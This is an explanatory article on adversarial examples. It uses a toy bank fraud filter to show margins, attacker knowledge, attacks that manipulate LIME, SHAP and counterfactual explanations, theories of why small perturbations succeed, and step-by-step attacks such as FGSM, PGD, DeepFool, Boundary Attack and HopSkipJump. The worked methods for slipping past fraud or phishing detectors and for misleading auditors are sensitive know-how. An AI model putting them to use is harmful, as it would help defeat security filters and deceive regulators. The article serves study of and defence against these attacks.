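# Adversarial inputs near decision boundaries, and the attacks that use or manipulate explanations

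## What is a decision boundary, and when is an input near it adversarial?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a loan applicant as approved or refused. Most classifiers first compute a numerical score from the input, then apply a rule that turns the score into a class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary receive different classes, however close together they are. An attacker can therefore take an input that the classifier gets right and change it slightly so that it crosses the boundary and the classifier gets it wrong.

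Spam filters were an early target. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and also Lowd and Meek, showed that senders could get messages past simple linear filters in this way. In 2013 teams led by Szegedy and by Biggio found an effective general method that also worked on neural networks, and Szegedy's team coined the term "adversarial examples". This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later research concerns explanations, meaning the output of software that gives reasons for a classifier's decisions. Attackers can use explanations to help them, and can also falsify them.

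### A fraud filter with two features

For example, a bank's fraud filter might describe each payment by two numbers: x1, the size of the payment, and x2, how unusual the merchant is for that customer, both on a convenient scale. The score is f(x) = 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 9, and the filter flags the payment when the score is positive. The decision boundary is the line 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 9. If a thief makes a payment at (2, 1), its score is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the filter correctly flags it.

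Suppose the thief changes the input by δ = (δ1, δ2), called a perturbation. This changes the score by 3·δ1 + 4·δ2. The thief needs to lower the score by 1, which brings it to exactly zero. That is enough because zero is not positive. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary, which depends on how distance is measured. Three measures are common.

| Distance | Size of a change | Margin of (2, 1) | Cheapest change |
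|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the changes to all features, ignoring sign | 1/4 = 0.25 | lower x2 by 0.25 |
| L2 | straight-line length | 1/5 = 0.2 | lower x1 by 0.12 and x2 by 0.16 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | lower both by about 0.14 |

The L2 figure is the length of the shortest path to the boundary, which meets the line at right angles and so runs along the direction of the weights (3, 4). Moving one unit in that direction changes the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so lowering the score by 1 takes 1/5 of a unit. The nearest boundary point is therefore (1.88, 0.84), which satisfies 3 × 1.88 + 4 × 0.84 = 9. L1 adds up the changes to all the features, so the thief does best to change only the feature with the largest weight. L-infinity counts only the largest single change, so the thief does best to change both features at once.

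The right measure depends on what the attacker can do. Someone altering a photograph can usually change every pixel a little, which suits L-infinity. A thief who can split a payment but cannot choose another merchant controls only x1 and must lower it by 1/3, or about 0.33. If the bank recorded x1 on a scale ten times finer, the same reduction would count as 3.3. Vassilev and colleagues warn that in security applications an altered input must also be one that could exist, and that methods designed for continuous data such as images tend to produce impossible network traffic or program files. An input is therefore near the boundary only in relation to a particular attacker, when its margin is small compared with the changes that attacker can make.

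A classifier's score and confidence can rise without making its prediction any harder to overturn. Suppose the bank multiplies all three numbers in its formula by ten. The payment at (2, 1) now scores 10 instead of 1. If the filter converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, as is usual, its confidence that the payment is fraudulent rises from 73% to more than 99.99%. But neither the line nor the payment has moved, so the margin is still 0.2 and the prediction is as easy to overturn as before.

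Real classifiers have more than two features, often many thousands, and their boundaries curve. When there are several classes, the classifier usually picks the one with the highest score, so the boundary lies where the two highest scores are equal. The same definitions apply, but the simple formula for the margin does not. Other research covers why margins are so often small and how attackers find the nearest point on the boundary when no formula gives it.

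### Adversarial examples and honest errors

An adversarial example is an input that the model classified correctly before a small, deliberate change made the model misclassify it. The payment moved from (2, 1) to (1.88, 0.84) is one if it is still a theft. The NIST glossary definition covers any modified input that causes misclassification or misbehaviour once the model is in use, without limiting the size of the change. In the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), an attack is a small modification x → x′ that changes the model's output, so that f(x) ≠ f(x′). The formula alone is too broad, because it also covers legitimate changes. A loan applicant who pays off a debt and then gets the loan has changed both the input and the output without fooling the model.

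The formula leaves out the true class, which Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) add in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*. They compare the model's answer f(x), the answer h(x) that a competent person would give, and the true class y. An ordinary attack starts with an input on which all three agree. It alters the input so that the model's answer changes but the person's answer and the true class do not, giving f(x) ≠ h(x) = y.

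The filter can make mistakes without an attacker. If a legitimate customer's payment happens to fall at (1.9, 0.9), it scores 0.3 and the filter wrongly flags it. A thief who has never heard of the filter may happen to make a payment at (1.88, 0.84), which the filter misses. That payment has the same two values as the earlier adversarial example. The two differ only in how they came about, and a bank that sees only the final payment may be unable to tell them apart.

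Ambiguity is different from closeness to the decision boundary. An input is ambiguous when its true class is hard for anybody to determine. Vadillo and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and judging sentiment in text, where experts err or the label itself is open to dispute. The margin depends instead on where a particular model's boundary lies. In a perfect classifier, the ambiguous inputs would perhaps be the ones near the boundary, but in an actual classifier an unambiguous input can be near it too. The payment at (2, 1) may be an obvious theft and still lie 0.2 from the boundary. The altered photographs in the research literature are typically of this sort, since people still easily recognise the original object.

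Vassilev and colleagues report a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by computing the nearest boundary point. The result suggests that most uncertain inputs are not adversarial, although it covers only one product and leaves out any page that fooled the classifier without being marked as uncertain.

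### What an attacker may know

How easily the thief can find the crossing depends on what the bank reveals. The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, classifies attackers by their knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data and parameters. The parameters matter most for changing a prediction because they let the attacker compute gradients, the rates at which the score responds to each feature. In the fraud filter these rates are 3 and 4, so one line of arithmetic gives the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attackers is to test a system against the worst case before anyone relies on it.

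A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can submit inputs and see the outputs, which the taxonomy calls query access. How much the attacker can learn depends largely on what the model returns. If the fraud filter returns its score, three queries are enough to recover its formula. The thief tries (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), receives 1, 1.3 and 1.4, and uses the differences to calculate the weights, 3 and 4, and then the constant, −9. A curved boundary would take more queries to recover, but the same differences would estimate its slope near the payment.

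With label-only access, the thief sees only "flagged" or "not flagged". Those three queries would all return the same label and reveal nothing about the weights. The thief can still locate the boundary by lowering x2 bit by bit until the flag disappears at 0.75, but this takes more queries. In the taxonomy, attacks that use only labels are called "decision-based", and those that use scores are called "score-based". Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of the model. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or know which features the bank computes but not how it weighs them. An attacker may also use the answers to queries to train a surrogate model, a copy of the hidden one, and then work out the perturbation on the copy with full white-box access.

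Query access, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, yields labels or confidences. Many deployed systems also return an explanation. A bank might tell a customer that the merchant was a major reason for declining a payment, or that a smaller payment would have gone through. Vadillo and colleagues point out that information about which features matter most, offered to justify a decision, also helps an adversary design an attack. How much an explanation reveals depends on the method that produced it.

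### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

Two of the best-known explanation methods produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Both methods work without access to the classifier's internals, because they only need its outputs on altered copies of the input.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction with a short list of weighted features. The weights are positive for features that support the predicted class and negative for features that count against it. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts removed, such as words deleted from a text or patches of an image greyed out. For tables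 of numbers, it can add random noise to each feature instead. It records the classifier's output f(z) on each copy z and fits a simple linear model g by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the input. A cap on the number of features keeps the list readable. The fraud filter is already linear, so LIME would recover its weights of 3 and 4 exactly if applied to the filter's scores with random noise and no penalty on the fit. For a curved model, the explanation holds only near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even there.

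SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answers a slightly different question: how did the score get from its average to its value for this input? The method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. One starts with the average score, reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each revelation moves the expected score, and averages these movements over every possible order. Suppose the average payment is (1, 0.5), so that the average score is 3 + 2 − 9 = −4. Revealing that x1 is 2 raises the score by 3 × (2 − 1) = 3, and revealing that x2 is 1 raises it by 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. The attributions are 3 and 2, and −4 + 3 + 2 gives the actual score of 1. In a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference; in general it does, hence the averaging. (The published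 formula for linear models starts from the constant term, here −9, which equals the average score if the features average zero. Here they do not.)

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one attribution of this additive form has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Computing this attribution exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Their Kernel SHAP method approximates it by keeping some features of the input, replacing the others with background values from the data, and fitting a weighted regression much as LIME does.

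LIME and SHAP can rank the features of the same payment differently without either being wrong. LIME ranks x2 first, with a weight of 4 against 3 for x1. SHAP ranks x1 first, with a value of 3 against 2 for x2, because this payment is further above average in size than in the oddness of its merchant. A thief who wants to make the smallest change to a single feature should lower x2, but choosing the feature with the largest SHAP value would lead them to lower x1.

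Instead of such numbers, a counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision, as advice on what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual search. Let x be the original input and p the model's probability of the outcome that the person wants. The algorithm looks for an input x′ that makes λ·(p(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′) small. The first term shrinks as the wanted outcome becomes more likely, the second grows with distance from x, and λ sets the balance between them. Many implementations start at x and change it step by step to lower this sum. A common choice for d is the L1 distance with each feature divided by its typical spread in the data, which deals with the problem of units. For the flagged payment, plain L1 distance would give "x2 at 0.75 instead of 1", a point on the boundary.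 When the person wants to overturn a refusal, researchers call the recommended change "recourse" and its size the "cost of recourse".

All these explanations stand in for a model that the reader cannot inspect, so it matters how well they match it. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the same answer as the model. Its weakness is that it depends on which inputs are chosen. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the model's behaviour on artificial copies of real inputs, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) observe in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that these copies are often off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model receives in real use. A close match on these copies therefore guarantees little about how the model treats actual customers.

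### Prediction, explanation and reader

An attack on the prediction succeeds when the classifier assigns the wrong class. The thief who moves a payment to (1.88, 0.84) wants the money to go through and does not care what explanation the bank's software would produce.

An attack on an explanation changes it while leaving the prediction roughly the same. Baniecki and Biecek classify these attacks by what the attacker alters. The attacker may perturb the input so that the attributions change but the class does not, or rebuild the model so that it decides real cases as before but yields different attributions. These attacks matter because people use explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that was meant to separate writing on Christianity from writing on atheism and scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have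 nothing to do with either subject. Someone who controlled the explanation could have hidden this reliance.

An attack can also target the person reading the explanation, and it succeeds if that person forms a false belief or makes a bad decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, call an explanation misleading when it leads a user to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a sound one, even though the explanation may have perfect fidelity. An attack can target both the model's prediction and the person. Vadillo and colleagues imagine a doctor who has made a wrong diagnosis while the model has made the right one. The attacker perturbs the scan until the model agrees with the doctor, changing the prediction in order to confirm the doctor's mistake.

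The attacks by Lakkaraju and Bastani and by Slack and colleagues target explanations and the people who rely on them, rather than trying to make a classifier mispredict. Lakkaraju and Bastani leave the input and the classifier unchanged and choose an explanation that omits the features a reader would object to. In their 2020 paper, Slack and colleagues wrap a biased model so that LIME and SHAP return harmless attributions. Their 2021 paper uses a small perturbation that could be confused with the thief's, but the perturbation's main purpose is to obtain easier recourse for a favoured group from a model that looks fair to an auditor.

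In both papers by Slack and colleagues, the attacker is the model's owner, who knows every parameter. The regulator inspecting the model has only black-box access.

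## Why do small changes so often cross the boundary?

Before 2013, research on image recognition generally assumed that a network which classified a photograph correctly would also classify near-copies of it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by searching for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They used networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs and images from YouTube. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. Biggio's team reached the same result independently.

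Deliberately chosen changes can cause errors when larger random changes do not. One small network classified images of digits, each a grid of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in tiny "pockets" that, like the rational numbers, are too rare to meet by chance but so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) shows that such a classifier is possible in principle by describing one that sorts numbers by sign but reverses its answer for rationals. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier gets it right, yet there are errors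 arbitrarily close to every input. But the comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2014. Suppose a linear score has n features with weights w1 to wn, and an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. As with the fraud filter under L-infinity, the best choice is to change them all by the full ε. The score then moves by

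ε × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the average size of a weight. Suppose ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1. With two features the score moves by 0.002. With the 784 pixels of a digit it moves by 0.784, and with the 150,528 colour values of a typical photograph from ImageNet, a large public collection, it moves by about 150. No single value has changed by more than 0.01.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise changes the score so little. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score grows only with the square root of n. With equal weights, that change is 0.028 for the digit and 0.39 for the photograph.

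Tanay and Griffin object that the score usually grows with n as well. The L-infinity margin of a linear classifier is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which gave 1/7 for the payment at (2, 1). Extra features therefore shrink the margin only if they add proportionally more to that sum than to the score. To test this, they enlarged digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The number of pixels rose more than fiftyfold, but the change needed to flip 99% of the test digits stayed at about 0.16 per pixel. But enlarging an image adds hardly any information, so the test is weak evidence about photographs whose extra pixels contain real detail.

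Their other counterexample uses images of 10,000 pixels and has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can cross the boundary only by turning the right half grey, which a person would notice. Adversarial examples are therefore possible, but not inevitable, when a classifier has many features and a linear score.

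Real networks are not linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, work better than attacks that take one large step. If the score were linear, one large step would work just as well.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Suppose the bank's fraud filter gains a third feature, x3, which is the difference between two clocks that time each payment. The new score is 3·x1 + 4·x2 + 50·x3 − 9. The clocks have always agreed, so x3 has been zero in every payment so far. The weight of 50 has therefore never affected a decision, and no test on past payments would reveal a problem. But the L2 margin of the payment at (2, 1, 0) falls from 0.2 to 1/√(3² + 4² + 50²), or about 0.02, so a thief who can shift one clock by 0.02 can get the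 payment through.

Data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance until it almost touches the data, with little effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

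Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of a boundary to overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training examples. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers. One used regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, and its boundary tilted by 3% of a right angle from the boundary midway between the class averages. The classifier trained without the penalty fitted every corrupted image. Its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle, and its adversarial examples looked just like the originals.

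They conjectured that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same problem, but their experiments used only linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that some adversarial examples fool networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Chance features of one training set would not easily explain why a network that never saw that set makes the same mistakes.

### Directions that lead off the data

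*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that adversarial examples can occur without overfitting. Most possible grids of pixels look like static. Natural images form something like a thin sheet, or manifold, of low dimension k within a space of d dimensions. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. A network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points very close to it.

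To resist every change of size up to ε, the network must correctly classify every point in a tube of radius ε around the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, as the codimension grows, balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training examples fill a share of that tube that approaches zero. For a flat square sheet of area 1 with 100 examples and ε = 0.1, their upper bound on this share is 2π/d in d dimensions, which is about 63% in 10 dimensions, 6% in 100 and 0.6% in 1,000.

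The theorem shows how much space the balls leave uncovered, but a network need not be wrong there. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, can be right throughout the tube with exponentially fewer examples than a method that guarantees correctness only inside the balls. So something about how networks learn must bring the boundary close to the data.

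Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their model, the boundary starts in a random position relative to the sheet on which natural images lie. Training pushes it towards the images it misclassifies, mostly in directions that lead off the sheet, until it lies close to the sheet. Further training then makes shallow dimples, so that the boundary passes just below the cats, say, and just above the guacamole. An attacker can therefore cross it by moving an image a short distance off the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it does not move the image towards any real picture of guacamole.

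Shamir and colleagues watched both phases happen in simple problems with two or three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly early in training and then stopped falling. They also built an approximate model of the sheet and used it to restrict attacks. The average L2 change needed was 0.30 for an unrestricted attack, 0.305 for an attack that could only move off the sheet, and 1.87 for an attack confined to the sheet.

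That sixfold gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random slice with as many dimensions as the model of the sheet would produce a similar gap. The model had 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random slice of that size would contain only a small part of the direction to the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the distance to it within such a slice would be about √(3072/128) ≈ 4.9 times the margin. For ImageNet, the measured gap was 5.7-fold, and a random slice would give about 6.5.

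Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial examples have to leave the sheet. Stutz and colleagues found some on it in 2019. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that leaving the sheet cannot be the whole explanation. Shamir and colleagues cite the 2019 work as classing the examples on the sheet as ordinary failures to generalise.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the perturbation may contain real evidence for the wrong class. They call a pattern in the data a useful feature if it is correlated with the true class. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can break or reverse it. For example, a faint texture might reliably indicate a cat in real photographs but be easy to erase. Training for accuracy alone rewards a model for using such textures.

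In a well-known experiment, researchers perturb ordinary training images until a network assigns each one to a randomly chosen class, and then relabel each image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. A new network trained only on these images classified 62.0% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 33.4% in a harder version, where the new label was always the next class on the list, so a network relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer.

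Shamir and colleagues explain this result without referring to features. In their account, the perturbed images form a slightly shifted sheet, and a boundary fitted to that sheet with the new labels ends up almost where the original boundary was. They consider this explanation compatible with the one based on features, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Some adversarial examples do not seem to use shared features. Using a method that Nakkiran published in 2019, Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others of the same design. New networks trained on these examples did no better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call the examples "bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes were enough to restore the network's original answer in about 86% of cases.

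One experiment measured how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs, meaning quirks of a single network. Attacks made on one network were tested on four others that differed from it only in their random starting points. When each colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, about 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other four networks. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. This suggests that the nearest crossing is often peculiar to one network, while larger perturbations mostly exploit patterns that several networks have learned.

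*Natural Jammers* (2026) extends the features account beyond deliberate attacks, reporting that non-robust features can mislead networks on unaltered photographs. It also cites a 2023 objection that these features help only in supervised learning, where training data are labeled, which would make them more a property of the training method than of the images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images.

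### Why an attack on one model works on another

A surrogate model is useful to an attacker because adversarial examples can transfer between models. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, transfer occurred but was uneven. Adversarial examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while those made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit one 6.6% of the time. Some of their higher figures reflect a model's ordinary errors rather than transfer. One heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21% of the 100-unit network's adversarial examples, but it also misclassified 21% of the unaltered training images.

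In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues directly compared the boundaries of different models and found that they lie close together. A perturbation that goes a little past one model's boundary is therefore likely to cross another's too. According to the features account, the boundaries are close because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same predictive patterns. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem, but hope that the common shape of the sheet will help explain it. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the smallest perturbations are the least likely to transfer, so an attacker working on a surrogate should not stop at the nearest crossing.

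### How close measured boundaries are

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, because the attack may have missed a nearer crossing. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed exact points on the boundaries of trained networks and warned against relying on untested assumptions about a boundary's shape. He et al. (2018) examined larger neighbourhoods by taking random steps around adversarial examples. Such work suggested that errors fill whole regions, but it provided less evidence about the surroundings of ordinary images.

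In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the boundary around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For each image they searched for the nearest crossing, then for the nearest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. With an ordinarily trained network, the changes became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. The boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well, although up to 60% of the random samples there were excluded because they fell outside the permitted pixel values. These results are strong evidence that adversarial inputs do not lie in isolated pockets.

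Under their dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, to deepen the dimples and give the boundary sharper turns. But Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary and found that adversarial training makes it flatter near the images.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the regions that boundaries enclose. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The researchers argue that a region that extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those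 with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, and their regions were farther from a random starting point.

The measurements of dimension and distance are not independent, however. Each search starts from noise and stops when it reaches the target region, so if the region is close to every starting point, the images collected will be almost as varied as the noise. High dimension may therefore partly reflect the short distance rather than cause it.

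### Are only unusual inputs vulnerable?

Nearly all inputs to ordinarily trained image networks are vulnerable. The network that Crawford and colleagues attacked classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, was 66.5% when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. Changes of up to 1/255 made the network misclassify about 29% of the images it had got right, and changes of up to 3/255 about 96%. Low-margin images are misclassified first, but the rest are also misclassified at changes that are still hard to see.

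How often small changes cross the boundary depends on the model and the data. An adversarially trained network in the same study still had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, no image was vulnerable to a change that a person would miss. A fraud filter with two features has far fewer directions leading off the data than an image classifier does. The number of payments near its boundary depends mainly on where customers and thieves spend.

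## How do attackers find the nearest crossing?

Finding the fraud filter's nearest crossing takes one line of arithmetic, because the boundary is straight and the weights are known. A neural network's boundary curves through thousands of dimensions, so an attacker has to search for the nearest crossing. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient, while one with label-only access has to infer a direction from the classes the model returns. Feature attributions such as SHAP values can also guide the search, but the attacks described here don't use them.

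### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes every feature by the same amount ε in a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)).

L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce and which grows as the model becomes more wrong about the true class y. The method uses only the sign of each component of the loss gradient, ∇L. For the payment at (2, 1), the loss grows as the score falls, so the method lowers both features by ε. With ε = 0.14, the score is 0.02 and the filter still flags the payment. With ε = 0.15, the score is −0.05 and the payment goes through. The crossing is at ε = 1/7, which is the L-infinity margin, so on a linear score this single step moves toward the nearest crossing under that measure.

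On a curved boundary, the gradient at the starting point can mislead. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made a standard test of robustness in 2018, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α·sign(∇L(x(t), y))).

The projection Π moves any feature that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points. Both methods look for a crossing within a fixed limit, so to find the nearest one, attackers repeat the attack with smaller and smaller values of ε.

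DeepFool aims at the nearest crossing directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, for which the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the payment at (2, 1), f(x) is 1, w is (3, 4) and ‖w‖² is 25, so δ = (−0.12, −0.16). That step lands exactly on (1.88, 0.84), the nearest boundary point. The fraud filter lets a score of zero through, but an attacker usually needs to end up clearly on the other side, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. Here that would bring the score to −0.02.

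When the boundary curves, DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the current input, takes the shortest step to where that approximation equals zero, and repeats until the class changes. Suppose the bank's score were x1·x2 − 1, which also equals 1 at (2, 1). The gradient there is (1, 2), so the first step leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the score is 0.08. The second leads to about (1.787, 0.56), where the score is about 0.0005. The payment has moved 0.489, but the nearest point on the curve, at about (1.867, 0.536), is only 0.483 from the start. DeepFool misses it because each step after the first takes the shortest route from the current position, without accounting for the original one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees at most a crossing close to the nearest one, though in practice its perturbations are very small.

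When there are several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the closest boundary. It can also minimise L-infinity distance by changing every feature by the same amount at each step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Its average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method used one ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and its steps suit L-infinity, while the test measured L2. The slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found perturbations of almost the same length as DeepFool's, 2.4% against 2.3%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took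 about one.

### Walking along the boundary

When an attacker can see only the model's labels, small changes to an input far from the boundary don't show which way the boundary lies, because the label stays the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids this problem with the Boundary Attack, which starts from any input that the model already assigns to a different class from the original, such as an image of random noise. The attack then moves that input gradually closer to the original while keeping its label different from the original's.

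Each step combines two moves. Let x be the original, x′ the current adversarial input and D the distance between them. The attack draws a random direction and slides x′ sideways by a small fraction a of D, keeping its distance from x the same. It then moves towards x by a smaller fraction b of D. The proposed change η therefore satisfies, approximately,

‖η‖ = a·D and ‖x − x′‖ − ‖x − (x′ + η)‖ = b·D.

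The attack keeps the new input if the model still misclassifies it. Otherwise, it returns to the previous input and tries another random move. It also uses the model's answers to set its step sizes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all random sideways moves stay on the adversarial side. A much lower share suggests that the boundary bends noticeably over that distance, so the attack shortens its sideways moves. It also shortens its inward moves when too many fail, and stops once they are close to zero.

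On three ImageNet networks, the attack's median perturbation was only 12% to 24% longer than DeepFool's, even though DeepFool had full access to each network. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two commercial image recognisers from the company Clarifai. But the walk is slow because the attacker learns almost nothing from a rejected proposal. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that the original version needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on ImageNet.

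### Bisection and random probes

An attacker who has one input on each side of the boundary can locate a crossing between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Suppose the thief knows that the filter flags (2, 1) but allows (1, 1), which differs only in x1.

| Step | Payment tested | Score (hidden from the thief) | Answer | The crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | −0.5 | not flagged | 1.5 and 2 |
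| 2 | (1.75, 1) | 0.25 | flagged | 1.5 and 1.75 |
| 3 | (1.625, 1) | −0.125 | not flagged | 1.625 and 1.75 |

Three queries have narrowed the gap from 1 to 0.125, and ten would narrow it to about 0.001. The thief keeps the last payment that went through, (1.625, 1), which is 0.375 from the original. Further steps would bring that distance down toward 1/3, the smallest possible while x2 stays at 1. Bisection can't reach the margin of 0.2 because it only tests points on the line between its two starting points.

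To turn towards a nearer crossing, the attacker needs to know which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, estimates this from random probes. It first uses bisection to reach a point x′ very close to the boundary. It then tests B points around x′, each a small distance r away in a random direction u, and computes

v = (1/B)·Σ φ(x′ + r·u)·u,

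where φ is +1 if the tested point fools the model and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lead deeper into the adversarial region enter the average as they are, and directions that lead out of it enter reversed. The average therefore points roughly at right angles to the boundary, towards the adversarial side.

From the crossing at (1.667, 1), the thief sends four probes, one in each direction along x1 and x2. The filter flags the two payments that increase x1 or x2 and passes the two that decrease them. The average is v = (−0.5, −0.5), which is about 8 degrees off the correct direction, (−0.6, −0.8). HopSkipJump then takes a step along v. In the first round, the step starts out as long as the current distance to the original payment, and the attack halves it until it lands on the adversarial side. Here the full step of 0.333 leads to about (1.431, 0.764), which the filter passes. Bisection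 between that payment and the original finds a new crossing 0.232 from (2, 1), down from 0.333. Further rounds would bring the distance closer to 0.2.

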